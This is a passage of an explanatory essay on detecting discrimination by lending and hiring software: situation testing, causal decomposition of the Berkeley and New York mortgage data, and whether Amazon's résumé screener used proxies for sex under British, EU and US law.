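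The rule still holds the rest of the résumé fixed, and so assumes that two people with the same record deserve the same answer. This is usually reasonable for direct discrimination in hiring, because the employer is supposed to judge the record. But Kohler-Hausmann is right that it is a moral assumption, and a successful test cannot justify it. The test also does not cover what the model infers from the rest of the record. In Chen and Xiao's experiments, models identified an applicant's background about 76% of the time from a few sentences about activities and interests, with no name on the résumé.

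## Past lending decisions: situation testing without access to the system

Testing a model by swapping the name on a résumé requires being able to run the model again. A borrower's lawyer or a regulator often lacks that access and may have only a spreadsheet of each past applicant's sex, income, loan amount and result. The lender may have since replaced its software, or staff may have made some of the decisions. The usual method for such data is situation testing, which began with pairs of human testers.

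### Matched testers

The economist Marc Bendick told the EEOC in 2011 that situation testing sends two research assistants to apply for the same job, matched in appearance, manner and résumé and differing only in the characteristic under test. Testers repeat this with many employers, because a single employer might choose between two equally good applicants at random. *Situation Testing for Employment Discrimination in the United States of America* (Bendick, 2007) reported that more than 30 American studies over a decade had typically found discrimination by 20% to 40% of employers. The Justice Department and HUD use matched pairs of testers to investigate estate agents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Test Used to Ensure Fair Housing Also Can Combat Hiring Bias* (2022).

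In Europe, such tests help claimants shift the burden of proof. Ringelheim (2019), in *The Burden of Proof in Anti-discrimination Proceedings*, explains that under EU law a claimant must first establish facts from which a court can presume discrimination. The respondent must then prove that there was none. Claimants who allege direct discrimination usually struggle to link the worse treatment to the protected characteristic, and a matched tester who got a better answer helps to show that link. The Irish Labour Court has held that discrimination does not have to be the most likely explanation at this stage, as long as the court can reasonably infer it from the facts. Practice varies by country, and *Procedural issues in non-discrimination law* says only that some national jurisdictions accept situation tests as evidence.

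Testers cannot check a past lending decision by applying for loans now, but the bank's records may contain other applicants who resemble the person it refused.

### Finding similar people in the records

*k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention* (Luong, Ruggieri and Turini, 2011) turns this idea into an algorithm. "k-NN" stands for k nearest neighbours, the k people in a file most similar to a given person. For each applicant from a protected group, the analyst finds the k most similar people inside the group and the k most similar outside it, then compares how the bank treated the two sets.

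Suppose a bank refused a €20,000 loan to a nurse who earns €40,000. An analyst sets k at 8 and compares her with the eight female and eight male applicants most like her. The bank refused six of the women (75%) and two of the men (25%), a difference of 50 percentage points. If this difference exceeds a threshold chosen in advance, the analyst marks her case as possible discrimination.

Much depends on how the analyst measures similarity. A common measure, which Luong and colleagues used, averages the differences between two people over all n recorded characteristics:

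distance = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

For a number such as income, d is the gap between the two people's incomes divided by the range of incomes in the file. For a category such as occupation, d is 0 if the two people match and 1 if they don't. The calculation excludes the protected attribute and the bank's decision.

Suppose incomes in the file run from €20,000 to €120,000 and loans from €5,000 to €55,000. A male nurse who earns €50,000 and wants €25,000 differs from the refused woman by 0.1 on income, 0.1 on the loan and 0 on occupation, so his distance from her is about 0.07. A male teacher with the same income and loan as the woman has a distance of 0.33. A different occupation therefore counts as much as a €100,000 difference in income, a weighting that few loan officers would accept.

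Analysts can give important characteristics more weight when matching people. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes a method by Lenders and Calders that learns the weights from data. *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery* (2016) instead uses a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, to guide the search for similar people. With either method, matching people on a characteristic removes any effect that works through it. For example, matching on branch removes the effect of steering women towards a stricter branch.

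The choice of k, the number of neighbours, is a compromise. With k at 2, one unusual decision changes a refusal rate by 50 percentage points. With a large k, the analyst runs out of close matches and adds people who have little in common with the nurse. If the neighbours included everyone, the difference would be the overall gap between women and men. Organisations that send human testers often use 30 comparisons, according to *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025).

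Alvarez and Ruggieri also calculate a confidence interval for the difference. With a 5% significance level, its lower limit is

(p₁ − p₂) − 1.645 × √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / k)

where p₁ and p₂ are the refusal rates among the similar women and men. For the nurse this gives 0.50 − 0.36 = 0.14. Since the limit is above zero, the difference counts as statistically significant. However, the formula is unreliable for such small groups. A permutation test, like the one for Google's job ads, counts the ways to spread eight refusals over 16 people. At least six of them fall on the women in 849 of 12,870 ways, or 6.6%, which just misses the usual 5% limit. An analyst who repeats the test for each of 1,000 refused women should also expect some differences to look significant by chance.

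The threshold is partly a legal question. *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2017) gives 0.05 as an example and attributes it to Britain's 1975 sex discrimination law. But that Act set no percentage. It referred to requirements that a "considerably smaller" proportion of women than men could meet, and left the courts to decide what "considerably smaller" meant.

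After marking the suspicious cases, Luong and colleagues train a model on them to describe the kinds of applicants involved. They can also reverse those decisions in the file before a lender trains new software on it, so that the software does not learn from the original decisions.

### Comparing her with the man she might have been

Alvarez and Ruggieri take up Kohler-Hausmann's objection to comparing people who are alike in everything but race or sex. If being a woman has lowered someone's income, they argue, she should be compared with men who earn what she would have earned as a man. Their method, counterfactual situation testing, has four steps:

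1. Find the k women most similar to the woman who complains.
2. Use a causal model to calculate the profile she would have had as a man.
3. Find the k men most similar to that profile.
4. Subtract the men's refusal rate from the women's, and calculate a confidence interval.

As an invented example of the second step, suppose that in the model, being a woman lowers income by €8,000, and savings are 30% of income plus an amount that varies from person to person. A woman earns €35,000 and has €12,000 in savings, which is €1,500 more than 30% of her income. As a man, she would earn €43,000. Under the model's assumption that the €1,500 would stay the same, her savings would be 30% of €43,000 plus €1,500, or €14,400. The analyst looks for men with about €43,000 in income and €14,400 in savings.

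Alvarez and Ruggieri tested the method on 5,000 simulated loan applicants, including 1,712 women whose salaries and account balances they had lowered. The simulated bank approved anyone whose salary plus five times the account balance exceeded $225,000. They also used real data on 21,790 applicants to American law schools, but invented the admission rule, a cut-off on grades and test scores that only 505 of them passed. The table shows how many people each method marked as possible victims when k was 15.

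| Data | Attribute | Situation testing | Counterfactual situation testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Sex | 55 | 288 |
| Law school | Race | 33 | 256 |
| Law school | Sex | 77 | 78 |
| Law school | Race and sex, both tests positive | 5 | 8 |
| Law school | Race and sex as one attribute | 14 | 130 |

The bank's rule uses only salary and balance, so changing only an applicant's sex would never change a decision. The correct number of direct discrimination cases is therefore zero, and all 55 cases in the first row are false alarms when testing for it. The larger numbers do not mean that the older method missed direct discrimination.

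The published averages suggest how the 55 differences arose. On the bank's scale, the women in those comparisons average about $224,800 and the men about $227,900, and the pass mark lies between the two. The men were only slightly better off, but because the cut-off was sharp, this was enough to produce refusal rates of 59% for women and 15% for men. Any analyst who works from records faces this risk near a cut-off, and a confidence interval does not remove it, since 44 of the 55 differences were statistically significant.

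In a typical case among the 233 additional ones, the bank had refused 92% of the women and 99% of the men whose finances were similar to the woman's, so it was no harder on women than on men in the same position. It had refused only 5% of the men who resembled her calculated male profile. This difference shows how much her lower salary and balance reduced her chance of a loan, but not that the bank used her sex. Alvarez and Ruggieri therefore treat their method as a test for indirect discrimination. A paired query changes only the entry for sex, whereas their method also changes everything that the causal model derives from it.

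In the law school data, the older method did about as well when the attribute was sex, and it found more statistically significant cases (57 compared with 43). The newer method's advantage therefore depends on how strongly the model links the attribute to people's grades, test scores or finances.

Alvarez and Ruggieri also compared their results with counterfactual fairness, which tests whether the same person would have received a different decision as a man, with a man's finances. This was true of 376 of the 1,712 women. When they counted each woman and her male counterpart among the neighbours, they found all 376 and another 44. In those 44 cases, the bank would have treated the woman and her counterpart alike but treated their neighbours differently. Alvarez and Ruggieri value the neighbours because they show whether one person's result fits a pattern. But an analyst who can run the bank's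 rule on the male profile already knows whether the woman would have received a different decision, and the neighbours only add information about other people.

### Two attributes at once

The last two rows of the table concern women who are not white. Alvarez and Ruggieri distinguish multiple discrimination, where the test finds discrimination against a woman by race and, separately, by sex, from intersectional discrimination, where they treat "non-white woman" as a single attribute and compare her with everyone else. They found 8 cases of multiple discrimination and 130 of intersectional discrimination. They say this supports legal scholars who warn that a law recognising only multiple discrimination will overlook many victims. They write that EU law recognises only multiple discrimination, although the EU's 2023 directive on equal pay mentions intersectional discrimination.

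The results show that requiring two positive tests is a bad rule. Among the women who tested positive only for the combined attribute, the average refusal rates in the test for race were 93% for similar non-white applicants and 23% for similar white applicants. In the test for sex, they were 96% for similar women and 94% for similar men. Sex made almost no difference, so these women failed the requirement despite strong evidence that race made a large one.

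But for the same reason, most of the 130 cases do not show a special disadvantage from being both non-white and a woman. The comparison group for the combined attribute includes white women and white men, so an effect of race alone would produce a large difference. An analyst looking for a combined effect would have to compare non-white women separately with non-white men and with white women, and see whether the two differences together fail to explain the whole gap. The imaginary Finnish applicant who needed 130 points is an example of a combined effect, because removing either penalty alone would not have got him the loan.

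### The direct path in Berkeley's admissions

Situation testing examines one applicant at a time, whereas Zhang and colleagues estimate the effect of a protected attribute across a whole dataset of past decisions. They draw a causal graph to separate the routes by which the attribute can affect the decision. In their example, race can affect a loan through income, which a lender may legitimately consider, through the applicant's postcode, which they count as indirect discrimination, or through an arrow that runs straight from race to the decision. They define direct discrimination as the effect along this arrow, which is how decisions would change if the bank believed that Black applicants were white and everything else stayed the same.

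The best-known data for such an analysis come from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted about 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, recall how the statistician Peter Bickel explained the gap. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjusting for this he found that they did slightly better than men. Textbooks often reprint the figures for the six largest departments:

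| Department | Men who applied | Admitted | Women who applied | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| Total | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

In the simplest graph, sex affects admission directly and through the choice of department. The direct effect for women is then

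Σ P(department | woman) × [P(admitted | man, department) − P(admitted | woman, department)]

where Σ means adding up the results for all six departments. In words: leave every woman in the department she chose, apply that department's admission rate for men, and see how the total changes. The departments would have admitted 555 women. They actually admitted 557. The direct effect is therefore about a tenth of a percentage point, in women's favour, and the choice of department accounts for the entire gap of 14 points.

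If each department had instead admitted men at its rate for women, the men's overall rate would have risen from 45% to 52%, mainly because of department A, which admitted women far more often than men and received 31% of the men's applications but only 6% of the women's. So the direct effect is close to zero for the women who applied and about seven points for the men. Anyone who reports a single figure has to say whose applications it covers. Departments C and E also admitted women at slightly lower rates than men, which can't be seen from the total.

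Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, add a third, "spurious" component for common causes, such as education that affects both religious belief and hiring. They prove that the observed gap always splits into direct, indirect and spurious parts. An analyst who has recorded all the common causes and intermediate variables can calculate all three from past decisions. In one of their simulations, the direct effect lowered the disadvantaged group's chances by 81 percentage points, but an indirect effect of nearly the same size offset it, so the two groups' success rates differed by less than one point.

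### New York mortgages

*Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) cites a review of 414 articles that found no study applying counterfactual fairness to actual credit records. Rajamanickam, who works for a credit union in New York State, analysed 89,465 mortgage applications that lenders there reported to the federal government for 2022. The lenders refused 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of white applicants.

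The calculation resembles the one for Berkeley, with finances in place of departments. Rajamanickam estimates how often lenders refuse Black and white applicants with the same finances in similar neighbourhoods. He then averages the difference in refusal rates over the financial profiles of white applicants. To estimate the indirect effect, he keeps the refusal rates for Black applicants and replaces white applicants' finances with those of Black applicants.

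| Effect of race on refusals | Percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 7.9 | not given |
| Direct | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Through finances | 6.1 | 4.1 to 8.0 |

The ratio of debt to income accounts for 2.4 points of the indirect effect, credit scores for 1.6, income for 1.4 and the size of the loan relative to the property's value for 0.7. Rajamanickam equates the direct effect with disparate treatment and the indirect effect with disparate impact. On that reading, about three-quarters of the gap falls outside what the CFPB now treats as discrimination under federal credit law.

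The estimate of the direct effect is fragile. Its interval almost reaches zero, and the data do not contain credit scores. Rajamanickam inferred them from the interest rate on approved loans and the lender's stated reason for each refusal. If a lender rejected a Black applicant because of race but gave "credit history" as the reason, the analysis would record a low credit score and attribute the refusal to it, which could make the direct effect look too small.

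Other problems could make the direct effect look larger than it is. The neighbourhood variables he lists for these data do not identify individual lenders. If Black applicants more often went to strict lenders, the analysis could find a direct effect even though no lender treated anyone differently. The bank with a strict branch by the hospital appeared to penalise women for the same reason. The records also mix automated decisions with human ones, so the 1.9 points do not measure the behaviour of any particular system.

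Rajamanickam calls the figure a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination. He argues that it holds even if unrecorded factors, such as inherited wealth, affect both applicants' finances and lenders' decisions. But his proof assumes that people with a certain financial profile are refused at the same rate as other people would be if they were given that profile. This assumption fails if people with good finances also have wealthy families and lenders take that into account. The figure is better read as an estimate that assumes there are no such unrecorded factors.

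### What an analyst has to assume

The same problem affects the nurse's case. Suppose the bank ignores sex and approves everyone in her comparison groups who has a guarantor and refuses everyone who does not. If two of the eight women and six of the eight men had guarantors, the bank would refuse six women and two men, as in the records. An analyst whose file has no column for guarantors cannot distinguish this bank from one that penalises women. At Berkeley, missing data on qualifications could instead hide discrimination. If the few women who applied to department A were exceptionally well qualified, the department could have favoured men over equally qualified women and still admitted a larger share of the women.

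Rajamanickam calculates how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain away the direct effect he finds. It would need to be about 1.7 times as common among Black applicants and multiply the risk of refusal by a similar amount, which he concedes is a modest requirement. The calculation is useful because it quantifies a vague worry, but it does not show whether such a factor exists.

An analyst also needs comparable people in both groups. If a bank has no male customers who resemble the nurse, the algorithm will still return the eight nearest men, however different they are. Alvarez and Ruggieri allow for a maximum distance, which would leave some complaints without an answer, but that is better than comparing the nurse with men who are unlike her. The problem is milder in Department B at Berkeley, where the admission rate for women is based on only 25 applicants.

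Finally, the causal graph has to be right. Rajamanickam places neighbourhood before race in the graph, so he holds it fixed. But Black applicants live in neighbourhoods with much larger minority populations partly because of past segregation. He acknowledges that treating neighbourhood as an effect of race would increase the indirect effect and reduce the direct one, which is already small.

Counterfactual situation testing depends on the graph even more, because the analyst needs exact equations to calculate what a woman's income would be if she were a man. Alvarez and Ruggieri think there may be no true causal model, and want the people involved in a dispute to agree on one to use. That might work in a negotiation, but in a lawsuit the bank has an incentive to propose equations in which sex hardly affects income, and the records alone may not be enough to disprove them.

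### Why records alone cannot settle it

Kilbertus and colleagues prove a general limit on what we can learn from records. They first specify which variables may legitimately carry an effect of the protected attribute, as the choice of department might at Berkeley. They call any effect of the attribute on a prediction by another route unresolved discrimination. Their theorem covers fairness criteria that depend only on how often each combination of attribute, features, outcome and prediction occurs. No such criterion can determine in general whether the most accurate possible predictor has unresolved discrimination. The proof uses two causal graphs that can produce identical data, only one of which has unresolved discrimination.

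Suppose, as an extreme case, that every woman in a file is a nurse, every man is a docker, and the bank approves only the dockers. The bank may be deciding by occupation or by sex, and we can't tell which from the file because both rules would produce the same decisions. More records of the same kind would not help us tell the rules apart, but the bank's decision on a single female docker would.

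This does not contradict Zhang and colleagues' claim that direct discrimination can always be measured from records, because that claim assumes the graph is correct. Kilbertus and colleagues ask whether the correct graph can be identified from the data. Sometimes it can, if the data satisfy a condition called faithfulness. This condition requires every statistical independence in the data to follow from the structure of the graph, which rules out effects that happen to cancel exactly. But Kilbertus and colleagues expect designed systems to break it quite naturally. A developer who tunes one input to offset the influence of another creates such a cancellation.

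### When to run the system again

If the bank still has the complete inputs and the version of the software it used at the time, it can avoid most of these difficulties by rerunning the old applications with only the entry for sex changed. A guarantor whom the bank never entered in the program cannot have influenced the program's output, and one whom it did enter stays the same in both runs. The complete inputs may include more than the bank would give an outsider.

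Records are still necessary when nobody can repeat the decision. Austria's employment service deleted most of its job-seeker program, and a loan officer who overruled a score in 2019 would now know about the complaint when deciding again. Rerunning the software also tests only the software, so it would miss an officer who approved men with low scores and refused women with the same scores. An analyst could rerun the software to test the scores, then use situation testing to compare the officers' decisions on men and women with similar scores.

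The two methods can also follow each other in a lawsuit. Ringelheim points out that the party accused of discrimination often holds the documents that could prove it. Under EU law, that party must explain itself once a claimant has raised a presumption of discrimination. Statistics can contribute to a presumption of direct discrimination, although sixteen neighbours of one nurse are probably too few on their own. If the same pattern appeared around hundreds of refused women, the bank would have to answer it, and could produce the guarantors or rerun the applications. If the rerun changed no decisions, the entry for sex would not explain the refusals, but another entry might have stood in for it.

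## Amazon's résumé screener: when a system uses a stand-in for sex

Software that has no entry for sex cannot be tested by changing that entry, but it may still respond to something that indicates an applicant's sex, as Amazon's experimental recruiting tool did. The Reuters article *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) described the tool.

Amazon started a project in Edinburgh in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught them to recognize about 50,000 terms from past résumés. Most résumés Amazon had received over ten years came from men. By 2015 the company realized that its ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club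 captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured résumés with verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to the word "women's" and the colleges, but they might still have disadvantaged women in other ways. The models also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

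Dastin's account comes from five people who spoke anonymously. It does not give the size of the penalty, the names of the colleges or the outcome that the models learned to predict, or specify whether the tool had an entry for sex. The sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Nobody outside the company can tell whether any applicant missed out on a job because of the word "women's".

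### A test with nothing to change

If the tool had no entry for sex, it satisfied noninterference, because its output could not depend on an input it never received. Computer scientists call this approach "fairness through unawareness", and few of them think it is enough. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) explains that the remaining inputs usually contain the same information in another form, such as a name or a browsing history. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes the same problem in insurance, where models effectively reconstruct a forbidden attribute from neutral features.

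Many computer scientists would still say that the tool did not discriminate directly. *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment*, for example, reserves the term "direct discrimination" for systems that explicitly take a protected attribute as a feature. The causal definition makes the question more debatable, because a word that appears almost only on women's résumés could count as an input that represents sex, much as a name does.

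### Pension age and women's colleges

*Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, 2022) argues that some widely used algorithms may discriminate directly, contrary to the common view that biased algorithms are mainly a matter for indirect discrimination law. The distinction matters because an employer can justify indirect discrimination, perhaps by showing that its software accurately predicts who will succeed. In *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, Kelly-Lyth (2023) doubts that such accuracy should count for much. If biased managers decide who gets promoted, software that accurately predicts promotions is only predicting those managers' biased decisions.

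British and EU law recognise two kinds of direct discrimination that could apply here. Discrimination is inherent when a decision uses a criterion inextricably linked to a protected characteristic. It is subjective when the characteristic influences the decision-maker's reasoning, consciously or not.

The model case for an inherently discriminatory criterion is *James v Eastleigh*, in which a council pool charged men aged 60 to 64 but not women of that age. The council's rule referred to pension age, not sex. According to a case summary by the law site Swarb, the criterion was inherently discriminatory, so the House of Lords did not need to ask why the council had chosen it.

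British judges call the link in *James* an "exact correspondence". Weerts and colleagues explain that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected characteristic, but the criterion need not disadvantage everyone who has it. The pool's rule was direct discrimination even though it did not harm men over 65.

On this test, the strongest complaint about Amazon's tool is that it penalized graduates of women's colleges. If a college has only ever admitted women, a penalty for its graduates falls only on women, even though most women studied elsewhere. The word "women's" is a less exact match for sex because a man might have coached a women's football team or volunteered at a women's shelter. The verbs are a very poor match, since plenty of women write "executed" and many men do not.

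The EU's Court of Justice has been less strict. It treats pregnancy as inextricably linked to sex, and marriage as linked to sexual orientation in countries where same-sex couples cannot marry. In *WABE* (2021) it held that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous signs of belief can be direct discrimination because some religions require such signs. There was no exact correspondence, since the ban would also affect someone wearing a large political badge. A court that followed this reasoning might treat "women's" as a stand-in for sex despite the male football coach. But in *Jyske Finans* (2017) the Court refused to presume a person's ethnic origin from their country of birth. After that judgment, it would be hard to treat the surcharges for drivers born in Ghana or Morocco as direct ethnic discrimination on this basis.

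Weerts and colleagues, three of whom wrote *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, think one principle explains these cases. A woman can say that she would not be pregnant but for her sex, and a Muslim employee that she would not wear a headscarf but for her religion. They require the link to be deterministic, not just a statistical tendency. They admit that no court has stated this rule and that the case law is not always consistent.

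They divide a claim of inherent discrimination into two parts:

- **Proxy capacity.** The input, or a combination of inputs, is inextricably linked to the protected characteristic.
- **Proxy use.** The system uses that input in a way that leads to worse treatment. The input need not be the main cause, but it must have a significant influence.

The photographs in a face-recognition system reveal skin colour, so they can stand in for race, but this does not prove that the system uses skin colour against anyone. Similarly, a graduate of a women's college would have to show that her college significantly lowered her rating and that the rating led to worse treatment.

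### A biased manager's choices

Favoring certain verbs might count as subjective discrimination. Kelly-Lyth notes that in Britain, a manager's unconscious bias can support a claim of direct discrimination. Suppose a manager has been giving women lower marks for years without realizing it, and a model learns to predict those marks from the wording of résumés. It would be odd if automating the manager's decisions turned direct discrimination into indirect discrimination, which the employer could try to justify.

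A model has no conscious or unconscious thoughts for a court to examine. Weerts and colleagues point out that judges have decided these cases intuitively, by asking what influenced a person, and have not developed a test that engineers could apply to software. They therefore limit their framework to inherent discrimination and warn that a system could pass it and still discriminate directly.

### The case for calling it indirect

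*Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) distinguishes masking, where a company deliberately uses postcodes to hide ethnic discrimination, from cases where a company's software picks out postcodes by accident. It concludes that the accidental cases are probably more common and are usually indirect discrimination. Nothing in Dastin's account suggests that Amazon was masking. The company found the bias itself and tried to remove it.

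Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, argue that discrimination is direct rather than indirect if the decision-maker sees a person's protected characteristic as a reason to treat them badly. Software arguably does not see anything as a reason, and Amazon seems not to have considered being a woman a reason for a low rating. But this approach fits badly with *James*, where the council's reasons did not matter.

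*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), which examines systems that respond differently when a prediction is uncertain, treats the legal question as open. It finds that indirect discrimination is the more plausible claim against those systems because uncertainty is not tied closely enough to any protected characteristic. The same reasoning would apply to the verbs in Amazon's case, but much less to the penalty for women's colleges.

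Supporters of the indirect view worry that if every statistical link between an input and sex or race made a system directly discriminatory, employers and lenders could hardly use predictive software, however good their reasons. Almost every input has some such link. This is a good argument against treating the system's reliance on the verbs as direct discrimination, but not against the narrower claim of Weerts and colleagues, because few inputs are inextricably linked to sex.

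In the United States, most scholars assume that a system avoids disparate treatment if it leaves out the protected attribute, unless someone chose the other inputs to harm a group. *Algorithmic discrimination*, a review of US legal practice, therefore discusses Amazon's tool as a disparate-impact case. Federal agencies have largely abandoned such cases, so an applicant would now probably need a private lawsuit or help from a state. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) notes that one can also argue that a model shows disparate treatment if it relies on features that carry the same information as the protected attribute.

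### What makes an input a proxy

Lawyers and computer scientists often call an input a proxy without agreeing on what that means. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) compares the definitions in use and finds that they rest on different relationships. Three are especially relevant here. An input may be correlated with the protected attribute, be caused by it directly or indirectly, or be used because of what it reveals about that attribute. The table applies these definitions to the word "women's" as a stand-in for sex, a postcode as a stand-in for race, and a shop's minimum height for staff as a stand-in for sex.

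| What makes it a proxy | "Women's" | Postcode | Minimum height |
|---|---|---|---|
| It correlates with the attribute | Yes | Where neighbourhoods are segregated | Yes |
| The attribute is one of its causes | Yes | If race affects where people live | Yes |
| The system uses it because it reveals the attribute | Probably | Depends on why it predicts the outcome | No, if staff must reach high shelves |

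The simplest definition of a stand-in is any input that correlates with the protected attribute, but this covers too much. Tschantz uses the example of a genetic test for sickle cell anaemia. The gene is more common in some racial groups, so the test result correlates with race, yet a doctor who uses it to predict the disease is not using it as a stand-in for race. Correlation also depends on the population. Tschantz imagines an input strongly correlated with a protected attribute in Atlanta but not in Georgia as a whole.

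The direction in which an auditor measures the link between a word and sex also matters. A résumé that contains "women's" was almost certainly written by a woman, but a woman's résumé won't necessarily contain the word. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) requires a perfect proxy to predict the attribute and also be predictable from it. The word "women's" fails this test, even though anyone reading the résumé can infer the applicant's sex from it.

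Weerts and colleagues found a similar problem in a well-known dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. They used mutual information to measure how much one variable reveals about another, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the two are interchangeable). A person's relationship to the householder scored only 0.271 for sex, because categories such as "not in family" include many people of both sexes. But of the people recorded as "husband", 19,715 were men and one was a woman, and of those recorded as "wife", 2,328 were women and three were men. An auditor who looked only at the score could miss that these two categories identify sex almost perfectly.

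Kilbertus and colleagues instead define a proxy causally, as a variable that the protected attribute affects, directly or through other variables, and that the analyst chooses to label a proxy. Women join women's chess clubs because they are women, so the word "women's" on a résumé qualifies. Sex also affects height, so a minimum height qualifies too unless the analyst decides not to label it a proxy. The causal graph does not distinguish the chess club from the height requirement, so the analyst has to judge which effects are acceptable. Postcodes are even harder to classify, because analysts disagree about whether race affects neighbourhood or neighbourhood affects race.

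This definition also excludes some inputs that work well as stand-ins. An employer that wants to avoid high healthcare costs might ask applicants whether they are willing to collect shopping trolleys. Tschantz points out that this willingness neither causes low healthcare costs nor results from them. Good health leads to both, so the question still helps the employer screen out people who are ill.

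The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination by how an input is used. It occurs when the input is useful to the decision-maker because of its link with the protected attribute. For example, if women drive more safely than men but an insurer may not use sex, its model might give part-time workers a discount simply because more of them are women. A shop manager's use of height would not count if the manager would need tall staff even if men and women were the same height on average.

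This definition separates a substitute for sex from an ordinary job requirement better than the other two. But it does not match the legal boundary exactly, because Prince and Schwarcz themselves classify the unintentional form as disparate impact. It is also the hardest to apply, because an auditor has to find out why the model uses an input.

### Changing the stand-in

The causal test extends to proxies by intervening on the suspected stand-in. For Amazon's tool, a tester could submit a résumé with "women's chess club captain", submit it again with "chess club captain", and compare the ratings. If p is the suspected proxy and a stands for all the other inputs, the system passes when

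s(p₁, a) = s(p₂, a) for all p₁, p₂ and a

This test is noninterference applied to the proxy instead of the protected input. Weerts and colleagues expect it to work for a word like "women's". It is harder to apply to writing style, because a tester would have to rewrite the résumé in a style a man might have used and change nothing else.

Kilbertus and colleagues also intervene on the proxy, but they let its effects on other inputs follow. Their condition for a prediction R and a proxy P is

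P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′

The two tests can give different results. Suppose studying at a certain women's college leads people to take two fewer programming courses than they would elsewhere, and a model adds 3 points for each programming course. If the model doesn't use the college's name, changing only that name leaves the score unchanged, so the model passes the noninterference test. But attending the college lowers a person's score by 6 points because it leads them to take fewer programming courses, so the model fails the test of Kilbertus and colleagues.

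To pass it, the model would need to cancel the loss by adding 6 points for the college. The model would then fail noninterference, because changing the name of the college on a résumé would change the score. If only women can attend the college, the 6 extra points would also invite a complaint of direct discrimination from men. For a claim of direct discrimination, changing the résumé alone is the better test, because it shows how the system treats the résumé it receives and doesn't require a model of how colleges affect careers.

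Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a system passes their test if it leaves out the proxy and the proxy does not affect any other input. The word "women's" would roughly meet the second condition, since adding it to a résumé does not change the applicant's degree or experience.

### Evidence that the word stands for sex

A lower rating for "women's chess club captain" shows that the word "women's" matters, but not that it matters because it reveals sex. The model might mark down any club that limits its membership. A tester can check by trying "men's chess club captain". If that résumé keeps its rating, the penalty is not for single-sex clubs in general. The tester can also try other signs of sex, as auditors of language models do with names. Amazon's models reportedly favoured men in three ways, through a word, two colleges and certain verbs. Together, these are stronger evidence that the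 models had learned to distinguish men from women than any one of them would be alone.

Someone with the training data can look for more direct evidence. Suppose an employer's recruiters have given 1,000 past applicants scores out of 100, and a model learns to predict those scores.

| Past applicants | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Men (none with "women's" on the résumé) | 800 | 60 |
| Women without the word | 160 | 50 |
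| Women with the word | 40 | 54 |

The recruiters scored women 10 points lower than men, but they scored women who had led a women's club 4 points higher than other women. The 40 women who used the word average 54 points and everyone else averages 58.3, so a model given only the word learns to subtract 4.3 points for it. If the auditor retrains the model with sex as an additional input, the model learns to subtract 10 points for being a woman and add 4 for the word. This change from a penalty to a bonus shows that the word had been standing in for sex.

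Tschantz describes this comparison as a test for omitted variable bias, which occurs when a model leaves out a cause and attributes its effect to something related. Researchers have used it to test whether credit-based insurance scores stand in for income. Huang and Hooker recommend it for insurance prices and contrast it with training a second model to predict the protected attribute from the other inputs. If the second model predicts the attribute well, that shows the inputs could stand in for it, but not that the pricing model uses them that way.

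The comparison becomes unreliable when the proxy and the attribute almost always occur together. If every woman's résumé in the file contained "women's", we could not tell from the data whether the word or the applicant's sex had lowered the scores. Some training methods would split the penalty equally between them, and others would assign it almost arbitrarily to one.

Tschantz also suggests training the model on data in which the proxy no longer reveals the attribute, to see whether the model still uses the proxy. He cautions that there is no standard way to prepare such data and that the choice of method can determine the result. Scattering the word "women's" at random over men's and women's résumés would not work, because the word would lose its connection with leadership as well as with sex. Here it would be better to train the model only on women's résumés, where the word cannot distinguish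 women from men. The model would again learn a bonus of 4 points.

### Deleting the input

Amazon responded by making its models neutral to particular terms. This removes a known penalty, but other terms can carry the same information. Checking for every substitute in advance is hardly practical, because a pair of terms can reveal what neither reveals alone, and 50,000 terms form about 1.25 billion pairs. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a boys' school that later admitted girls. Neither the school's name nor an applicant's age is a reliable sign of sex, but an older applicant who went there must be a man. They also warn that in such a large search, some combinations will, by chance, seem to reveal sex.

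Deleting one part of a combination of inputs can increase the disparity between groups. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) constructed a dataset in which two inputs together served as a proxy for group membership. Removing one of them and retraining the model increased the measured disparity from 14.0% to 24.8%.

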